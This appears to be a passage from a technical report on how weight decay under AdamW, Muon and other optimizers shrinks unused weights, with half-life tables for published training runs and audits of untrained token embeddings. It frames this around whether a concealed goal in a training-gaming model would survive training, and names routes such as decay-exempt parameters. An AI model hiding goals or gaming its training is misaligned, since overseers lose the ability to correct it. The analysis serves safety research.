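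If the gradient is zero on average but noisy, the old value still fades at the rate $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$, but the weight does not approach zero because noisy updates keep changing it. AdamW's weights are an average of past updates, which Wang and Aitchison estimate reaches back about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or a million steps in this example. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the norm at which a weight matrix settles when its gradients are pure, independent noise. For a single weight, the formula gives a typical size of about $\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$, or 0.007 with these settings. A weight can therefore stay well above zero in size long after it has lost whatever it originally encoded, and measuring only the sizes of weights will not reveal the loss.

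### Parameters that escape decay

Developers usually exempt some parameters from weight decay, most commonly biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its outputs, and the gains of normalization layers, which rescale each value after normalization. Wang and Aitchison, for example, applied no decay to normalization layers in any of their experiments. Practice varies for embeddings, the vectors that represent the entries in a language model's vocabulary. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) applies decay to them in case it helps stability at larger scale, although tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model suggested that leaving it out might be slightly better. The developers of the open model OLMo 2 exempted embeddings.

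A parameter that is exempt from weight decay and has no gradient keeps its value throughout training. This could preserve a small part of a dormant circuit, such as the vector for a word that never appears in the training text. The rest of the circuit would probably still decay, because developers normally do not exempt the weight matrices that process the vector.

Gains might give dormant weights more protection. Wen and colleagues point out that if a gain feeds into a weight matrix, dividing the matrix by some number and multiplying the gain by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Suppose decay halves every weight in the matrix. Training can restore the active circuits by doubling the active weights, which leaves the dormant weights at half strength, or by doubling the gain, which also restores the dormant weights' effect. Real training could do some of each, and the more it relies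 on the gain, the less a dormant circuit loses relative to the active ones.

Some parameters are exempt from decay because of how the software works. In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, the optimizer takes its usual step, including the decay, when a parameter's gradient is zero, but skips the parameter when it has no gradient at all. By default PyTorch deletes the old gradients before each new pass, so any parameter that is not used in that pass has no gradient and does not decay.

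PyTorch makes this distinction for whole arrays, and an array usually holds an entire weight matrix. A neuron that never activates still belongs to a matrix that the network uses on every input, so its weights get gradients of zero and decay. An output layer for a task that the developers have dropped is a separate array, and its weights may stay unchanged. To escape decay this way, a concealed goal would have to occupy whole arrays that no training example uses, which seems unlikely for a goal that steers the model's ordinary behaviour.

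### Muon

The newer optimizer Muon treats idle weights somewhat differently from AdamW. Its original version had no weight decay. According to *MuonAll* (2025), developers added AdamW's decay mechanism when they scaled Muon up to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model. One reason to add decay is that Muon's weight matrices keep growing without it. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the growing size of the matrices' rows. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) lists Microsoft's 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2 among the models that use Muon for their hidden-layer matrices.

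The decay factor is again $1-\eta\lambda$, but the rest of the step is not the same. Adam treats each weight separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of averaged gradients. Any matrix acts along a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own strength, or singular value. Muon keeps the directions and sets every nonzero strength to 1. This can give an update to a weight that has no gradient:

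$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.89 \\ 0.89 & -0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-right weight has a gradient of zero, yet Muon moves it by 0.45 times the learning rate. For a weight of 0.02, that is more than 200 times the decay in the same step. If a whole row or column of the gradient is zero, as it is for a neuron that never activates, the corresponding updates are also zero and only weight decay changes those weights. Muon therefore lets the weights of an inactive neuron decay just as AdamW does, but it may overwrite a single zero-gradient weight with updates that come from the gradients of other weights in the matrix.

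Setting all strengths to 1 also amplifies faint gradients. If the gradient has strength 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, Muon takes equally large steps in both. A faint but consistent gradient therefore holds weights in place against decay under Muon too, unless noise swamps it. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) derives the counterpart of Xie and Li's bound. With weight decay, Muon solves a problem in which each matrix has a spectral norm of at most $1/\lambda$. The spectral norm is the most by which a matrix can stretch any vector.

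The modified rule in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* lowers the decay coefficient along with the learning rate. AdamC, a variant of AdamW discussed in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), applies the same idea to layers followed by normalization. Developers may have limited reason to switch to such rules. In 81 training runs on small models, *Tune the Baseline First* found that most of the reported advantage of scaled decay for Muon disappeared once the ordinary version was tuned equally well, though a small real advantage remained and grew with model size.

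### Cautious weight decay

Ordinary decay sometimes works against the gradient, shrinking a weight that the loss is trying to enlarge. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, switch the decay off in those cases. Their rule is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(u_t + \lambda\,\mathbb{I}(u_t w_t \ge 0)\,w_t\right)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A positive $u_t$ lowers the weight, so for a positive weight the condition holds when the update already points toward zero. Chen and colleagues report lower final losses for AdamW and Muon on language models with up to 2 billion parameters.

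For an unused weight, $u_t$ is zero, so the product is zero, the condition holds, and the weight decays at the full rate. But any consistent gradient that enlarges the weight, however small, switches the decay off, so the threshold of 0.002 disappears. If the gradient is pure noise, the condition holds about half the time and the old value fades at about half the usual rate. Cautious decay therefore protects slightly used weights more than AdamW does, but it doesn't protect unused ones.

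Whether cautious decay shrinks a weight whose update is exactly zero depends on how the condition is written. *IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for training small language models, writes it as $\operatorname{sign}(u) = \operatorname{sign}(w)$. The sign of zero is zero, which does not match the sign of any nonzero weight, so a weight with zero update would never decay. That is probably unintended, because *IMU-1* describes the method as still regularizing weights that the optimizer is not actively using.

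Chen and colleagues also analyse training after the loss has stopped improving, in an idealized setting without noise. There, cautious decay shrinks weights while the gradient of the loss stays at zero, and it stops where no weight can shrink further unless another grows. This would block some of the movement that the replacement argument needs. In the earlier network whose two weights must sum to 2, ordinary decay moves the weights from (2, 0) toward (1, 1). Under the idealized cautious rule they would stay at (2, 0), because the first weight can shrink only if the second grows. Noise in real training could still move them away from (2, 0).

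### Optimizers that fix the norm

Some 2026 optimizers drop weight decay from the main weight matrices and hold each matrix at a fixed size. Hyperball, which Wen and colleagues introduced, takes a step of fixed relative length and then rescales the whole matrix to the norm it had at the start of training:

$$W_{t+1} = R\cdot\frac{W_t - \eta R\,\hat{u}_t}{\lVert W_t - \eta R\,\hat{u}_t\rVert}$$

Here $R$ is the initial norm and $\hat{u}_t$ is the update scaled to length 1. Wen and colleagues estimate that, for models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would need 20–30% more training data than Hyperball with Muon's updates to reach the same loss, so developers have a reason to adopt Hyperball.

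The rescaling shrinks idle weights even without a decay term. Suppose a matrix has three weights, (0.6, 0.8, 0), with a norm of 1, and the first weight is idle. Adding 0.1 to the third weight raises the norm to about 1.005, so rescaling to 1 reduces the idle weight to about 0.597. In general, with a Hyperball learning rate of $\eta$, an update at right angles to the current weights multiplies the norm by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so rescaling shrinks an idle weight by a fraction of about $\eta^2/2$ at each step. At a learning rate of 0.01, the idle weight's half-life would be about 14,000 steps.

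*HyperTransfer* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if only the direction of a weight matrix affects the loss, an optimizer that keeps the matrix's norm fixed can follow the same sequence of directions as one with weight decay, given a suitable learning-rate schedule. In experiments on a modified GPT-2, an older language model, the two loss curves were nearly identical. Matrices that point in the same direction have the same proportions between their weights, so a weight with little or no gradient shrinks relative to the active weights around it equally fast in both runs.

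The equivalence is exact only for matrices whose overall scale has no effect on the loss, which is only approximately true in real language models. Some parameters also remain exempt. Wen and colleagues apply Hyperball to the attention and feed-forward matrices but train embeddings and normalization gains with plain Adam, which does not shrink a parameter that has no gradient.

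## The half-life of unused weights in pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Under AdamW, the fraction of an unused weight that remains after a training run depends on the learning rate, the decay coefficient and the number of steps. The values developers have published for many models imply that a long pretraining run can shrink an unused weight to almost nothing, whereas later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning hardly change it.

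### The half-life formula

With a constant learning rate $\eta$ and coefficient $\lambda$, the fraction of an unused weight left after $t$ steps is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^t \approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

Setting this to one half gives the half-life:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\eta\lambda} \approx \frac{0.693}{\eta\lambda}$$

A learning rate of $10^{-3}$ with a weight decay coefficient of 1, which is typical of small experiments on grokking, gives a half-life of 693 steps. A learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ with a coefficient of 0.1, as in large-scale pretraining, gives about 23,000 steps. A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with the same coefficient, which is closer to the settings used in reinforcement learning, gives 6.9 million steps, so 10,000 steps shrink an unused weight by only about 0.1%.

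When the learning rate changes during a run, the fraction left is the cumulative decay introduced earlier:

$$\prod_t (1-\eta_t\lambda) \approx \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_t \eta_t\Big)$$

The exponent is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, multiplied by minus the weight decay coefficient. For example, suppose a run takes 10,000 steps at $3\times10^{-4}$ and then lowers the rate linearly to zero over another 10,000. The rates add up to 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. With a coefficient of 0.1, the exponent is −0.45, so $e^{-0.45}$, or about 64%, of the weight is left.

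Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, use the same product to calculate how much of a network's random starting weights survives training. They show that this amount depends, to a close approximation, only on the average learning rate and the number of steps. Whether the high rates come early or late therefore makes no difference for a weight that is unused from the first step, but it makes a large difference for one that falls out of use partway through, because only the rates after that point count.

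### AdamW weights as a moving average

Wang and Aitchison make the view of AdamW's weights as an average of past updates precise by rewriting the step as

$$w_t = \Big(1-\frac{1}{\tau}\Big)w_{t-1} + \frac{1}{\tau}\,q_t, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}, \qquad q_t = -\frac{u_t}{\lambda}$$

This is the formula for an exponential moving average of the values $q_t$, with a timescale of $\tau$ steps. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ and a coefficient of 0.1, the timescale is about 33,000 steps. An update from 33,000 steps ago counts about 37% as much as a new one, and an update from 100,000 steps ago counts about 5% as much. The half-life is 0.69 times the timescale.

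For an unused weight, every new $q_t$ is zero, so the average gradually shrinks toward zero. Bergsma and colleagues caution that the moving-average view ignores how updates depend on the current weights. This matters for active weights, since their gradients change when decay shrinks them. An unused weight's gradient stays zero as the weight shrinks, so the moving average describes it exactly.

Some evidence suggests that the timescale matters in practice. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* tested finished models on the batches they had trained on, in the original order, to see which parts of the training data the final weights reflected best. The weight decay timescale affected the result far more than the timescales of Adam's two gradient averages did. However, the experiment measured loss on training data and did not track unused weights.

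Longer training erases more of an unused weight unless developers lower the decay coefficient to compensate. Wang and Aitchison trained image classifiers and a 124-million-parameter language model on datasets of different sizes. The best coefficient fell as the dataset grew, while the best moving-average timescale, measured in passes through the data, changed little. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) similarly measures the timescale as a fraction of the whole run. If that fraction is one fifth and the learning rate is constant, an unused weight keeps $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of its value, however long the run is. Keeping the fraction fixed means lowering the coefficient for longer runs, but many developers use 0.1 regardless of length, so their longer runs erase more.

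### What published pretraining recipes imply

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a pretraining run on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The weight decay coefficient was 0.1. The learning rate rose to $2.2\times10^{-4}$ over the first 2,000 steps and stayed there until the model had processed 10 trillion tokens. It then fell to a tenth of that value over 4.3 trillion tokens and remained at or below that level for the final 500 billion. Most steps used a batch of about 63 million tokens, which implies about 243,000 steps for the whole run. The learning rates at all these steps add up to about 45. Multiplying by the coefficient gives an exponent of about −4.5, so an unused weight keeps about 1.1% of its original value.

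The successor models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used Muon for most of their weights, also with a weight decay coefficient of 0.1. Under Muon, the calculation applies to weights such as those of a neuron that never activates, but not to every weight with zero gradient. The learning rate stayed at its peak "for most of the training", so the ranges in the table below assume that it was at its peak for between half and nearly all of the run.

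*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, gives the learning rates and batch sizes for a 7-billion-parameter model. The half-life calculation for this model assumes a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 and an ordinary cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls smoothly from its peak to its final value. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses a much smaller model, with 100 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens.

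| Pretraining run | Peak learning rate | Coefficient | Steps | Half-life at peak rate | Unused weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-million-parameter research model | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ | 0.1 | 19,000 | 35,000 steps | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $2.2\times10^{-4}$ | 0.1 | 243,000 | 32,000 steps | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ | 0.1 | at least 350,000 | 35,000 steps | 0.1–0.4% |
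| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $2.7\times10^{-4}$ | 0.1 | at least 424,000 | 26,000 steps | 0.001–0.014% |
| Olmo 3 7B | $3.0\times10^{-4}$ | 0.1 (assumed) | 1.4 million | 23,000 steps | about $10^{-8}$% |

The half-lives are all similar, but the fraction of an unused weight that remains differs enormously because it shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The amount of training text doesn't reliably predict this fraction. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 2.5 times as many tokens as Olmo 3 7B, but its batches were much larger, so it took only about a sixth as many steps and its unused weights decayed far less. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model had twice the batch size and twice the peak learning rate of the 7B model. These two changes nearly cancel, so an unused weight would again keep about $10^{-8}$% of its value.

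The unused weights in the small research model kept 80% of their original size. Someone who looked for the effects of decay in a run of that size could find almost none and wrongly conclude that decay also does little in a large run. Someone who studied grokking experiments, where the half-life is 693 steps, could make the opposite mistake and expect decay to be much faster than it is in any of these language models.

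### What happens after pretraining

After pretraining, developers usually continue with mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen text. They then fine-tune the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and often on pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning). In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

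*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 through all these stages, starting from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after about 1.9 million pretraining steps. It used AdamW throughout and reports the settings for each stage. The next table adds Olmo 3's mid-training and its extension to longer texts, again assuming a coefficient of 0.1.

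| Stage | Peak learning rate | Coefficient | Updates | Half-life at peak rate | Unused weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, mid-training | $2.1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.1 (assumed) | 48,000 | 33,000 | 61% |
| Olmo 3 7B, longer texts | $2.1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.1 (assumed) | 12,000 | 33,000 | 88% |
| OLMo 2 1B, mid-training | $7.4\times10^{-5}$ | 0.1 | 24,000 | 93,000 | 92% |
| OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0 | 13,466 | no decay | 100% |
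| OLMo 2 1B, preference tuning | $2.5\times10^{-6}$ | 0 | 2,905 | no decay | 100% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.01 | 5,208 | 139 million | 99.997% |

Mid-training can still shrink an unused weight noticeably. The two Olmo 3 stages together would reduce it to 54% of its starting value. The later stages have almost no effect, for reasons that aren't specific to Olmo 3.

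Some developers turn weight decay off for fine-tuning, and others leave it on. *OLMo* (2024), which describes the first OLMo model, used a coefficient of 0 for both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) used a coefficient of 0.1 and a learning rate of $4\times10^{-5}$ for continued training with TRL, a popular fine-tuning library. That gives a half-life of about 173,000 steps, much longer than most fine-tuning runs. Even if the OLMo 2 run above had used a coefficient of 0.1 in supervised fine-tuning, an unused weight would have lost only about 2% of its value. LoRA freezes the original weights, so they don't decay at all.

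Reinforcement learning typically uses much lower learning rates than pretraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports rates between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-7}$ for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports $2\times10^{-6}$ for a 32-billion-parameter model, which would give a half-life of about 3.5 million steps with a weight decay coefficient of 0.1. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) used the VeRL library with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a coefficient of 0.01, PyTorch's default for AdamW, which gives a half-life of about 69 million steps.

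With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, reinforcement learning would need about 45 million steps to shrink an unused weight as much as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining did, which is more than any plausible run would take. A larger learning rate or coefficient would reduce that number, so the result depends on these settings and not on reinforcement learning itself.

### When rounding removes the decay

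At the lowest learning rates, rounding may prevent even the tiny decay that the formula predicts. In the common 32-bit format, the numbers just below 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so any value within about $3\times10^{-8}$ of 1 is rounded to exactly 1. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a coefficient of 0.01, the decay factor is $1-10^{-8}$, which rounds to 1.

The optimizer's code determines whether this matters. PyTorch's standard AdamW code applies decay with `param.mul_(1 - lr * weight_decay)`. Python computes the factor in higher precision, but when the weights are 32-bit, the factor is rounded to 32 bits and becomes exactly 1. PyTorch's fused version, which combines operations for speed, subtracts the decay from the weight instead. The weight still doesn't change, because the decay is less than half the distance to the next 32-bit number.

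These losses never accumulate, because each step starts from the same stored weight. The half-life of 69 million steps is therefore infinite in practice. With a coefficient of 0.01, decay has no effect at learning rates below about $3\times10^{-6}$. The reinforcement learning stage of the OLMo 2 pipeline is below this threshold, so an unused 32-bit weight would keep all of its value there rather than 99.997%. With a coefficient of 0.1, the threshold is about $3\times10^{-7}$.

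Slightly above the threshold, rounding can make decay faster. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a weight decay of 0.1, the intended factor is $1-10^{-7}$, but the nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about $1-1.2\times10^{-7}$. Each product is then rounded too, and a weight takes about 6.3 million steps to halve, compared with 6.9 million according to the formula.

Rounding has a much larger effect in bf16, a 16-bit format that developers use to save memory and time. A bf16 weight changes only if a step removes at least 0.2% to 0.4% of it, depending on the weight's value. At DeepSeek-V3's peak learning rate, decay removes 0.0022% of a weight per step, so it would have no effect on weights stored only in bf16. Training programs commonly avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights for the optimizer to update and using bf16 for the other calculations.

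A program that stores its weights only in bf16 loses small gradient steps as well. Near 0.02, bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of $10^{-6}$ does not change the weight. Some programs use stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with a higher probability for the closer value, so that both decay and small gradient steps are preserved on average.

### Computations that pass through several matrices

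The half-life describes a single weight, but a circuit usually multiplies a signal by several weight matrices in turn, so its output shrinks faster than the individual weights. Suppose a dormant circuit computes $y = w_3 w_2 w_1 x$. If decay reduces each weight to 90% of its value, the output falls to $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of its original size.

If decay multiplies every weight by $f$, a signal that passes through $n$ unused matrices in series shrinks by

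$$f^n = \exp\Big(-n\lambda\sum_t\eta_t\Big)$$

The half-life of the output is therefore $\ln 2/(n\eta\lambda)$, which is $1/n$ of the half-life of the weights. The formula is exact for matrices with ReLUs between them and no biases, because halving the input to a ReLU halves its output. It is approximate for networks with biases or smooth activation functions.

Signals in language models often pass through several matrices in a row. In an attention head, one pair of matrices determines which positions the head reads from, and another pair determines what it copies from them. In the gated feed-forward layers of DeepSeek-V4 and Olmo 3, the output is roughly proportional to the product of three matrices when the gate is wide open. A dormant circuit that copies information with an attention head and then processes it in such a layer would therefore use five matrices, two for copying and three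 for processing. If weight decay left 90% of each weight, 59% of the signal would remain. The number $n$ counts the matrices along the signal's path, not the layers in the whole model, because signals in a language model can skip layers.

Behaviour doesn't always weaken in proportion to the signal that drives it. Attention heads turn scores into percentages with an exponential function. If one position's score is 8 higher than that of its only competitor, it gets 99.97% of the attention. If decay halves both of the matrices that produce the scores, the difference falls to 2, but the position still gets 88%. A circuit that only needs to push an answer over a threshold can also weaken without changing the answer, and then fail suddenly.

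Normalization between the matrices can restore the signal, but how much depends on the other values in the vector. If the dormant circuit produces a value of 10 and active circuits produce a value of 1, halving the dormant value reduces it by only about 1% after normalization. If the two values are swapped, halving the dormant value still reduces it by about half after normalization. A dormant circuit that dominates the vector on the inputs that trigger it would therefore fade little more than a single matrix does, while one that contributes a small part would fade almost $n$ times as fast as its weights.

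For weights whose overall scale doesn't matter, dormant weights should be compared with the active ones around them. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) distinguishes a phase in which a weight matrix's size is still changing from a later equilibrium. At equilibrium, the active weights stay roughly the same size overall, so the dormant weights shrink relative to them at the rate given by the half-life formula. While a matrix is still growing, its dormant weights shrink faster than this relative to the active ones.

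### When the decay starts to count

The shrinkage argument depends heavily on when training-gaming starts, because only the decay after then can support it. The following figures show how much of a weight would remain at the end of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining if it received no gradient after a given point.

| Tokens processed when the weight falls out of use | Weight left at the end | Signal left after five such matrices |
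|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | almost none |
| 5 trillion | 7.5% | 0.0002% |
| 10 trillion | 43% | 1.5% |
| 12.15 trillion | 81% | 35% |
| 14.3 trillion | 98.7% | 93% |

If a model stops using a goal after 10 trillion tokens, with about a third of the training data left, a goal that depends on five unused matrices in series could lose nearly all its influence. A goal that goes unused only for the last 500 billion tokens would keep almost all of its influence.

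Schedules that lower the learning rate to zero concentrate decay in the early part of training. If the rate falls in a straight line from the start, the last tenth of the steps contributes only 1% of the sum of learning rates. Under AdamC, decay depends on the square of the learning rate, so those steps would contribute only 0.1% of the total decay of an unused weight. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calculates that, under AdamC, the warmup and the end of a cosine schedule contribute little to the settling of weight norms.

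It is unclear when training-gaming would begin. Pretraining mostly rewards accurate prediction of text, so it gives a model less occasion to pursue goals than reinforcement learning does. But the boundary between the stages is not sharp. DeepSeek-V4's mid-training data, for example, included agentic data, which shows models carrying out tasks. If such data produced a training-gamer early in mid-training, weight decay would shrink its unused weights for the rest of that stage.

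If training-gaming starts during reinforcement learning, too little weight decay usually remains for the shrinkage argument to work. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 95,368 steps in pretraining but at most 3,000 in reinforcement learning. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, those 3,000 steps would remove 0.03% of an unused weight, and a signal passing through five unused matrices would lose only 0.15%.

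Developers could change this by returning a model to pretraining-like conditions after reinforcement learning. Repeating Olmo 3's mid-training and long-text stages would shrink each unused weight to 54% of its value, and a signal passing through five such weights in series to about 5% of its strength. The model would also see new text, and any text that engaged the goal's weights would give them gradients again.

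## What happens to unused parameters in released language models

The half-lives in the previous section are predictions from a formula. They can be checked against released language models, because many contain parameters that training never used. These belong to tokens that are in the model's vocabulary but not in its training text.

### Tokens that never occur in training

Developers usually fix a model's vocabulary before training, often using a different and smaller collection of text, so some tokens never occur in the training text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which triggers strange behaviour in some older models. Other tokens cannot occur, such as entries reserved for later use, padding that rounds the vocabulary up to a convenient size, and bytes that valid text never contains.

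Each token has a row of numbers in the model's input embedding matrix. The model looks up this row and passes it to the first layer only when the token occurs, so the row's gradient is exactly zero when the token is absent. Because all the rows share one array, weight decay still shrinks the unused ones unless the developers exempt embeddings.

The model also has an output matrix with one row per token, and those rows always receive some gradient. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final internal vector $h$ by every output row, which gives each token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. If a token $v$ is not the correct answer and the model gives it probability $p_v$, the gradient of the loss for its output row $e_v$ is

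$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_v} = p_v\,h$$

Softmax never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero, so the gradient for the token's output row isn't zero. With $p_v = 0.001$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the gradient is (0.002, 0.001), and training moves the row slightly away from $h$ to lower the token's score. For a token that never occurs, the gradient is tiny but tends to point in the same direction at each step. Under AdamW, that can be enough to keep weight decay from shrinking a weight to zero.

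Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use the same matrix for input and output, which is called tying. In these models, output gradients keep the input row of a token that never occurs from decaying to zero. These gradients only adjust the row to make the token an unlikely prediction, so they may not preserve its original contents.

Land and Bartolo (2024) used these facts in *Fishing for Magikarp* to search for tokens that models had rarely or never seen. In untied models, they looked for input rows with small norms. In tied models, where the norm is less informative, they looked for rows that pointed in the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused. They then checked the candidates with repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to output an ordinary token. A candidate counted as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% on all of these prompts.

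Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 14 of the 993 candidates they tested for Pythia 6.7B, but 2,450 of 2,966 for Qwen1.5 32B. One likely reason for Pythia's low count is that its vocabulary was built from the same dataset the model was trained on. For the open model OLMo 1.7, they could compare the norms with actual token counts, and the two correlated strongly across ten orders of magnitude.

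### An audit of 291 models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, measured the norms of the input embedding rows in 291 model repositories on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Ordinary rows have norms near 1. They looked for rows with norms below $10^{-6}$ and counted only tokens that the model's tokenizer can produce from text.

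| Embeddings | Repositories | With reachable near-zero rows |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 101 | 0 |
| Untied | 190 | 67 (35%) |

The affected tokens include pieces of Telugu and Basque words in Nvidia's Nemotron models and, in one Kimi model, the marker that opens the user's turn in a chat. Many of the 67 repositories are versions of Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, so they are not independent cases. Liu and colleagues note that fine-tuned models inherit near-zero rows from the models they started from.

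A small experiment supports weight decay as the cause. Liu and colleagues trained four small models with a vocabulary that included 500 tokens absent from the training text. They varied whether the embeddings were tied and whether weight decay applied to them. The input rows for the absent tokens shrank only when the embeddings were untied and weight decay applied. With a learning rate of 0.003, a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 and 3,000 steps, the formula predicts that each of these rows should shrink to about 41% of its initial size, and the measured values agreed to five significant digits.

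OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, provides a similar check at a realistic scale because its developers published both its training text and its settings. It has 251 near-zero rows, and none of their tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text. Of these rows, 250 have norms between $3.23\times10^{-12}$ and $3.50\times10^{-12}$. Given the usual size of the starting values, they have shrunk by a factor of about $e^{26.3}$, or

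$$\frac{26.3}{\ln 2} \approx 38 \text{ halvings}$$

The published settings imply an exponent of 26 to 27. The run took about 1.22 million steps with a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of $4\times10^{-4}$, which gives a half-life of about 17,000 steps at the peak. The agreement is not exact, since a difference of 1 in the exponent changes the final norm by a factor of 2.7.

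The sample covers less than 0.01% of the text OLMoE trained on, so a token missing from it could still have occurred in the rest. The norms are better evidence that these tokens never occurred. Random starting rows of OLMoE's size differ in norm by about 1.6%, and so do the 250 shrunken rows. These rows therefore all shrank by almost exactly the same factor, which is unlikely if some had received updates. The one remaining near-zero row has a norm of $6.5\times10^{-7}$, perhaps because its token occurred a few times early in training.

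An untied model with no near-zero rows may still have been trained with weight decay on its unused rows. A row's norm has to halve about 20 times to fall from 1 to $10^{-6}$. By the earlier calculation, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining shrinks an unused weight to 1.1% of its initial value, which is between six and seven halvings. We would therefore expect no near-zero rows in DeepSeek-V3 even if some of its tokens never occurred, and the audit found no reachable ones. It also found none in the OLMo 2 models, whose embeddings are exempt from decay.

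Other models have undergone far more decay than OLMoE. In Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, some rows have norms of about $6.6\times10^{-36}$. If these norms started near 1, they have halved about 117 times.

### Never-seen rows that are not close to zero

In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) found untrained rows that had kept a sizeable norm. Many vocabularies include a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, so that the model can spell out any character that lacks its own token. Thirteen of these bytes never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding. The researchers compared the rows for those thirteen bytes in four models with padding or reserved rows, which training had not used either.

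The last column of the table shows how many halvings would explain each norm if every model's starting values had a standard deviation of 0.02, roughly what OLMoE's figures imply. The developers may have used a different standard deviation.

| Model | Rows | Norm of these rows | Typical norm of trained rows | Implied halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | unseen tokens | $3.4\times10^{-12}$ | 0.11–0.60 | 38 |
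| Qwen3.8-27B | padding | 0.228 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | padding | 0.199 | 0.89 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | padding | 0.019 | 1.60 | 6.4 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 13 invalid bytes | 0.03–0.33 | 0.81 | 1.5–4.9 |

In the two Qwen models and the MiniMax model, the rows for invalid bytes have about the same norms as the padding rows. The simplest explanation is that the developers exempted embeddings from weight decay and started them at small values. The rows may instead have started larger and halved only a few times because the training runs had fewer steps or lower learning rates than OLMoE's. Zhang and colleagues describe the padding rows as untouched starting values, possibly shrunk by decay. The final norms are consistent with either explanation, but a copy of each model saved at the start of training would show which is correct.

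The norms of MiniCPM5's 13 byte rows are harder to explain, because the largest is about ten times the smallest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rows started at a normal size and shrank through weight decay without ever receiving a gradient. But if they had all undergone the same decay, their norms should be nearly equal, as they are in OLMoE. Perhaps some of these bytes occurred in corrupted text at different points in training.

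MiniCPM5 also has 478 reserved rows that are exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to someone having set them to zero, and weight decay alone would be unlikely to produce exact zeros. MiniCPM5 is one of the 67 models in the audit with near-zero rows, so weight decay may not have caused all of those rows.

### Tokens that occur rarely

Even occasional use seems to keep a row close to its normal size. In OLMoE, the row for every token that appeared at least once in the sample has a norm of 0.11 or more. A token that appears once in 364 million would occur about 14,000 times in the full training run, or roughly once every 90 steps. Under AdamW, a single gradient can offset thousands of steps of decay, so once every 90 steps is frequent by comparison.

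The byte study found a similar pattern. In Qwen3.8-27B, the typical norm is 0.78 for tokens that appear about once in every 180 million tokens of training text, and 1.11 for those that appear about once in every 5,600. The second group is about 30,000 times more frequent, but its typical norm is only about 40% larger. The frequencies are estimates from public text, because the developers have not published the training data.

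A model can handle a token poorly even when that token's row is of normal size. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using AdamW with weight decay coefficients between 0 and 2. They compared the ordinary average loss, which common tokens dominate, with an average that gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight.

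| Decay coefficient | Average loss | Loss with tokens weighted equally | Accuracy with tokens weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
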